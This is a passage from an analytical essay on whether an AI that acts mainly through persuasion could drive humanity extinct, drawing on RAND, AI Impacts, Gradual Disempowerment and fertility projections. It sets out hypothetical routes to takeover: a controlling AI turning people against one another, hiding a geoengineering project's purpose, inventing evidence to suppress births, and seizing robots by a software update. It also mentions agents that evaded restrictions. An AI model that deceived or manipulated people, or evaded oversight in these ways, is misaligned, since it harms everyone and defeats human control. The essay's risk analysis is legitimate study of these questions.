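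Dependence between events can also make extinction more likely. The first disaster would destroy hospitals, food stores and means of communication, leaving survivors less able to cope with the second. Unlike natural disasters, a deliberate attacker could also choose later methods to target the survivors. The RAND researchers, as quoted in The Sociable, recognise that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a population large enough to recover might still die out because it was so vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

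That last possibility complicates the question of direct agency. Suppose an AI system's actions left 50,000 people alive, and a huge volcanic eruption killed them two centuries later. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a freak coincidence of natural events can break the causal chain, just as a free human choice can. The AI system might therefore not count as the cause of the extinction, even though it caused mass death and left humanity exposed. If the survivors instead died in an ordinary hard winter because they had no tools or medicine, that would not be a coincidence, so it would not break the chain.

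In Scientific American, Vermeer recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the strongest greenhouse gases and watching more carefully for pandemics. Governments can do all three without settling these arguments about AI, because the measures would improve the odds of survival whether the danger came from an AI, a government or a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

### Control first, extinction later

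The Existential Risk Observatory objects mainly that RAND measured the wrong thing. People who take power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once an AI had control of humanity, it could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan". In the comments, someone who appears to be the essay's author adds that the AI could order one part of the population to kill the other, and would have billions of years to do it.

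The Dutch example partly supports this. The occupiers murdered about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, with help from Dutch officials and police, so control did come before most of the killing. But a German army had already invaded when the bombs fell on Rotterdam, and bombs alone might not have been enough. The occupation ended after five years because armies from outside the country defeated the occupiers. An AI with unlimited time would need to control the whole world, so that nobody outside its control could defeat it.

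The reply assumes that the AI has already won lasting control, which contradicts premises 3 and 4. One reader complained that the Observatory's essay "moves the goalpost", because RAND had set out to study extinction, not loss of control. If an AI did have such control, though, premise 5 would offer very little reassurance, because survivors could not hide forever from a ruler that never had to stop looking.

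Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report had judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Axios added that some AI agents had recently acted in ways that resembled the rogue agents people fear, presumably referring to cases like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Those agents showed some ability to get past restrictions, but they did not show that they could run anything for years against human opposition.

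### The last helpers

The Observatory's reply has another problem if the AI rules only by talking. Suppose it ordered half of humanity to kill the other half, then repeated the order among the survivors. After about 33 rounds, one person would remain, with nobody left to kill them. The AI would stop running long before that, because the people who operated its power supply would be among the dead.

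An AI that can act only through people loses its means of acting as they die. It can use helpers to kill other people, but it also has to get rid of the helpers. It could try to persuade the last helpers to kill themselves, but Bryan Caplan considers this the hardest case for persuasion, and the AI would have to succeed with every one of them. There seem to be two other ways around this problem.

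One possibility is that the final helpers die by the same act as everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligence to kill humanity, has described something like this, with everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The helpers might not know what they were doing, so they would not have to agree to it. But nobody would be left to correct a mistake or look for survivors, so the act would have to reach everyone. A persuader that could send people out again after a first disaster might succeed if that disaster killed 99.99 per cent of people, but one that had used up its helpers would need to kill 99.99999999 per cent at the first attempt.

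Geoengineering is a slower version of the same approach. People could carry out the work for some innocent-sounding reason and die years later from its effects, by which time the AI would not need them. The delay would mean that everyone would not have to die at once, but it would also give people time to notice that the planet was heating up, find out why and try to stop it. The AI would also have to hide the purpose of a very large industrial project, and Timothy B. Lee argues that workers tend to discover what they are building.

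The other way is for the AI to gain control of machines that can do what the helpers did. It might persuade people to build the machines, connect them and put it in charge of them, all for good commercial reasons. But it would then no longer be a system that can only persuade. It would resemble the AI system that steers an armed drone, which passes all three tests of direct agency.

An AI also can't persuade people it can't talk to. Some peoples in the Amazon, and the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, have almost no contact with the rest of the world. An AI could reach them only by sending someone or something, or by changing their environment. Humanity can also die out without anyone being killed if too few children are born.

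### Who would keep the machines running?

Richards and colleagues argued in their *Noema* essay that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it depends on human work. *A TAI which kills all humans might*, from the research group AI Impacts, describes that dependence in more detail. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) The specialised chips that run AI models last about five to seven years. Replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few important companies at each step, spread across different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is unwritten. Engineers learn it from experience and from one another, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

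An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it could not be confident of success without trying. AI Impacts expects people to notice an AI making its own chips or running its own electricity grid much more easily than an AI lying about its goals. An AI that killed everyone without first practising these skills would be risking its own existence.

The AI could instead persuade the skilled workers to carry on until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need the cooperation of everyone who mattered, across many countries and companies, which is harder than winning over a few people it chose itself. This probably overstates the difficulty, because companies already pay these workers to keep the machines running, and they would continue if they suspected nothing. The difficult part would be replacing them.

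The argument that an AI would spare humans because it depends on them applies only to an AI that wants to survive. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide, and that an AI without long-term goals might not care about its own future. Economics from the Top Down's *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023) claims that the existential risk from AI is "precisely zero" unless it has a body that can maintain and reproduce itself. This does not follow, because an AI would not need to outlive humans to kill them.

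A better argument is that an AI that depends on people would stop running before it could kill everyone, whatever its goals. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differing opinions about AI risk, attributes a version of this argument to one optimistic speaker. The speaker expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can sustain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would stop running and some humans would survive. The RAND team similarly expected the infrastructure that AI relies on to shut down as people died. This is the problem of the last helpers again, where the helpers are the engineers and power workers who keep the AI running.

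A reader objected that the AI Impacts essay overlooks partial solutions an AI might find. For example, a small system with spare chips and its own solar panels might run for years without a world economy to support it. But to kill anyone, the system would also need machines that could travel, handle objects and repair one another.

In 2026 AI still depends heavily on human upkeep, though software has taken over some of the supervision. *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a preprint on managing data centres, claims that software which monitors and adjusts a centre's electrical, mechanical and network equipment is already in use. Its conclusion also credits the data centre with "awareness of itself", so its claims warrant some caution. Even if they are accurate, somebody still has to replace a failing pump after the software spots it. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) stresses that AI agents depend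 on chip supply chains, electricity grids and cooling systems, and that robots have further needs, such as charging and maintenance. None of this resembles the fully automated chain from mine to data centre that Richards and colleagues described, and AI agents are still advertising for people to do small physical jobs.

Richards and colleagues expected robotics to progress much more slowly than AI, because machines are harder to copy than programs. They thought this would give people time to intervene. A RAND analysis of robotics and advanced AI suggests that people could have less warning, because millions of robots already in use might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. People would have built the robots slowly and openly for ordinary purposes, and the dangerous step would be the update. According to the same analysis, existing safety practices could reduce the risk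 if people applied them properly.

### What forecasters expect

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together subject experts and people with good forecasting records. They spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity and were rewarded for being persuasive. The experts remained considerably more worried about AI than the forecasters, and neither group changed the other's views much.

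Later estimates still disagree. Vermeer wrote in 2025 that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10 per cent, but he doubted that such numbers were much use for policy. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a researcher who has worked on the gradual loss of human power to AI wrote that humanity's complete disempowerment and extinction could be "more likely than not". A range this wide gives governments very little to plan with. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of possible causes, describes deep uncertainty and problems of method throughout the field. One problem is that nobody can build a record of successful extinction forecasts.

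People also use the word "doom" for different outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who used to head OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and joined the company's board that September. He expects people to lose control of a superintelligence permanently if they build one without more robust alignment. If that happened, he says, "most people could die", which is not a forecast of extinction.

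Sienicki and Sienicki offer a formula that helps to keep the two outcomes apart. Adapted to extinction alone, it is:

P(extinction through a catastrophe) = p × (1 − Q)

Here p is the probability that AI causes a particular kind of catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity survives it. If p were 10 per cent and Q were 99 per cent, the chance of extinction by that route would be one in a thousand. If Q were 50 per cent, it would be one in 20. Evidence about hacking or persuasion mostly concerns p, while RAND's work on survivors mostly concerns Q. Someone can therefore be very worried about such a catastrophe and still think extinction is unlikely.

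Forecasts of extinction from AI normally include every route, among them a person using AI as a weapon and an AI that already controls large numbers of machines. Even a reliable forecast would therefore give only an upper limit on the probability that a system restricted to persuasion would kill everyone. The problem of the last helpers is a reason to think the actual probability is a good deal lower.

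## Extinction through choices rather than killing

Everyone alive today will eventually die whatever AI does, and the species survives only because people have children who grow up to have children of their own. If too few people did so, humanity would die out without anyone being killed. The intermediary argument doesn't cover this case because it is based on the assumption that ending humanity means killing people.

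People might have too few children, come to favour being replaced by machines, or hand over decisions until they can no longer protect themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the last of these could happen. These routes largely avoid the obstacle in premise 3, that too few people would choose acts that end humanity, because no single act ends it. A woman who has one child instead of two, for example, has not chosen extinction. But these routes need the cooperation of nearly the whole world, whereas a plan to kill everyone might need only a few helpers.

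### One child per woman

A population replaces itself when women have about 2.1 children each. The figure is slightly above two because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born. Suppose an AI system persuaded the world to settle at one child per woman. Each generation would be 1 ÷ 2.1, or about 48 per cent, of the size of the last. Starting from the 8.2 billion people in the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the population after n generations would be:

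8,200,000,000 × (1 ÷ 2.1)^n

| Generations | Years, at 30 per generation | People left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 201 million |
| 10 | 300 | 4.9 million |
| 15 | 450 | 120,000 |
| 20 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 22 | 660 | 670 |

The population falls below 1,000 after about 22 generations, or some 650 years. The choice of 1,000 matters little, because estimates of the smallest population that could keep the species going range from about 150 to 40,000, and the population would fall from 40,000 to 150 in seven or eight generations.

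Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, made a more careful calculation that follows births and deaths by age in every country. If the world settled at 1.2 children per woman, the East Asian average, they project 1 billion people in 2340 and half that 40 years later. The simple formula gives a similar halving time of 37 years, but the decline starts later in the careful calculation because the world's population is still growing and fertility takes time to fall. If the population kept halving every 40 years after 2340, it would drop below 1,000 in about 3140. Spears and colleagues warn that such models aren't designed for very small populations.

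Some countries already have about one child per woman. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* gives 2025 rates of 0.87 for Thailand and 1.01 for Colombia. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that Singapore's rate also fell to 0.87 that year, despite generous payments to parents. The world average is more than twice as high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whose study Qazinform describes, estimate it at no more than 2.19 in 2026, just below their figure of 2.20 for global replacement. They accept that such a small gap could be a measurement error.

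For the 650-year calculation to come true, the world's average fertility would have to fall by more than half and stay there through every war, religious revival and change of government. Every state would also have to fail to find a policy that worked, and no technology could make children much easier to have or raise. Spears and colleagues calculate that if fertility began returning to replacement in 2125, the population would settle at around 8 billion. If it began in 2175, after a deep fall, the population would settle at 2 to 4 billion, still far from extinction. They also note that in 27 countries the average completed family has fallen below 1.9 children, and in none has it since risen to 2. That record covers only women born since 1950, so it gives reason to expect low fertility for decades, but not for 22 generations.

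### The descendants of those who refuse

A world average also hides differences between groups, which become more important with each generation. Suppose 1 per cent of people ignored the AI system and had three children per woman, and all their descendants did the same. The world's population would fall to about 690 million after five generations, then grow, and pass 8.2 billion again after thirteen. If only one person in a million ignored the system, those 8,200 people would still have about 21 million descendants by the 22nd generation.

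This assumes that the children copy their parents. A group with three children per woman grows only if more than 70 per cent of the children keep to its way of life, since 70 per cent of three is 2.1, the replacement rate. People's family sizes usually resemble their parents' only weakly. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* reports that people have only about 4 per cent more children for each additional sibling they have. Spears and colleagues cite research by Vogl that found such links too weak to raise a whole population's fertility meaningfully.

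A few tight-knit communities, such as the Old Order Amish in North America, still have large families. The Amish keep most of their children in the community and limit their use of technology, which would make them hard for an AI system to reach. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* describes growing scientific interest in the idea that the inclination to have children is partly genetic. If it is, the inclination would become more common as people without it left fewer descendants.

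*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* summarises a model of this contest by Kolk and colleagues. When children reliably took on their parents' preferences, people who wanted large families always came to dominate. Low fertility could last only if new ways of life that favoured small families kept appearing at a high rate. A persuasive AI might keep supplying them. But a larger share of each new generation would have parents who had resisted the last round of persuasion, so persuading people would probably get harder.

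### AI companions and births

An AI system could reduce births without arguing against having children if people found it better company than a spouse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that software can supply limitless affection and patience, which most people cannot easily get from other humans. They mention the rise of AI romantic partners and the growing number of people who call a chatbot a close friend, but they do not measure the effect on relationships or births.

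The evidence that AI companions reduce births is thin. Most of the fall in fertility came too early for them to have caused it. The United Nations (2024) puts the world rate at 3.31 births per woman in 1990 and 2.25 now. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered smartphones, housing costs, economic uncertainty and changing social norms, and found that none of these alone could explain the decline. Lonely people are also probably more likely to want an AI companion and less likely to have children anyway, so a link between the two could be mistaken for an effect of the companions. A convincing study would follow similar people with and without AI companions until they were past childbearing age, and today's companions are too new for that.

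To lower world fertility from 2.2 children per woman to one by this route alone, AI companions would also have to cause about 55 per cent of women, who would otherwise have had average-sized families, to remain childless. By comparison, OpenAI estimated that far fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment, and attachment does not stop anyone from becoming a parent.

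For decades, governments have used money and publicity to try to persuade people to have more or fewer children. Spears and colleagues cite evidence that policies to raise births have generally had little lasting effect, and that policies to reduce them often did considerable harm while achieving little. This suggests that family size is hard for outsiders to influence in either direction, although no government has been able to talk to each citizen every day.

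### Favouring replacement by machines

People might instead decide that machines deserve to inherit the Earth, perhaps because machines would be wiser or suffer less. Some philosophers define humanity broadly enough that this would not count as extinction. Nick Bostrom has used "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. An AI system could therefore promise that humanity would survive, and be telling the truth by Bostrom's definition, while expecting every human being to die.

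For replacement to happen, people who approved of it would still have to stop having children, give up what they need to live, or kill those who disagreed. Movements that discourage reproduction also tend to run out of members. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have only a handful today.

Beliefs that badly harm the people who hold them have usually died out with those people, or when their communities lost out to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, an anti-human ideology could flourish while its human followers disappeared. This is a good reason to doubt that harmful ideas will always die out. But an idea that circulates only among machines can't hurt anyone unless the machines control something people need.

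### Handing over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues describe how machines could come to control almost everything people need without any AI system planning it. They start from the claim that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

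If AI systems did most of this work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human decisions would lose business to those that did not. Countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might have as little need to please its citizens as some oil-rich states do now. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

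Attempts to repair one part of society could weaken another. For example, if the state supported everyone who had lost a job, people would come to rely on the government just as it stopped needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two stages. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop producing things that only humans want. The researchers say this could plausibly end in extinction.

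Their account of how people might lose influence is more convincing than the last step. Hungry people with access to land can grow food, however poor they are. To starve everyone, machines would have to seize nearly all the usable land and stop desperate people from taking it back, and extinction would then no longer result from people's choices. But this route avoids the problem of the last helpers. People would already have handed the mines, power stations and factories over to machines for ordinary commercial reasons, so the machines might no longer need human help.

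Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegating to an AI system does not by itself disempower people, since they may keep the right to overrule it and the means to replace it.

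Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies which profit from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this does not make defeat inevitable. But strikes, taxes and votes give people power because others need their cooperation, so resistance would work much better early on than after machines had taken over most of the work.

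### Would a voluntary extinction be bad?

Almost everyone agrees that killing all humans would be terrible, but philosophers disagree about an extinction that people chose. Some hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that lead to it. On this view, extinction need not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. Jan Narveson concluded that people have no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion from the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that living people would have no grounds to reject a rule allowing extinction if it did them no involuntary harm.

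Others think the absence of future people is a loss in itself. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" on utilitarian grounds. Derek Parfit argued that the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent of humanity is far smaller than the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Some philosophers also count the loss of art, science and unfinished projects.

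David Benatar takes the opposite position, arguing that coming into existence is always a harm because the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He would welcome extinction through childlessness but not through killing. In 2017 Thomas Metzinger imagined a benevolent superintelligence that reached a similar conclusion about human life. If an AI system used Benatar's argument to persuade everyone to stop having children, Benatar would consider the result an improvement, Sidgwick would consider it a catastrophe, and Narveson might not object.

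Even a freely chosen decline would probably involve suffering. Spears and colleagues calculate that at 1.2 children per woman, there would eventually be 1.5 people over 65 for every working-age adult, three times Japan's ratio in 2019. The last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it, unless machines did. Benatar himself suggests that having some children might be justified to make the ending less miserable. People who judge extinction only by its effects on those who live through it would therefore still have a reason to object.

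### Who would have done it?

In the birth scenario, the AI system kills nobody. Everyone who dies would have died anyway, so there is no identifiable victim, but humanity would have continued without the system's influence. If the system honestly argued against having children and people freely agreed, it would be very hard to call it the direct agent of extinction. It would fail the tests of nearness and free choice, and would pass the control test only if it was aiming at extinction and steering people towards it.

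If the system manipulated people, for example by inventing evidence that children born now would live in agony, their decision not to have children would not be an informed choice, and the free-choice rule would no longer protect the system. The reasoning in *Field*, the English whisky case, goes further, because the victim only had to be unaware of his companion's purpose. A couple who knew every fact about parenthood, but not that their trusted adviser was trying to end the species, would be in a similar position.

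This becomes less clear over many generations. A woman in the fifteenth generation might have one child only because everyone she knows did, centuries after anyone last heard the original lie. Her choice looks free, and millions of choices like it would come between the system's lie and human extinction. But if the system were still hiding its purpose and discouraging any recovery, it would still control the plan.

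Gradual disempowerment may have no direct agent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents, rather than one agent causing one decisive event. Each company, voter and AI system would contribute a little, and none would control the whole process. But if a single system had advised them all and concealed where its advice was leading, that system would be the direct agent under the control test.
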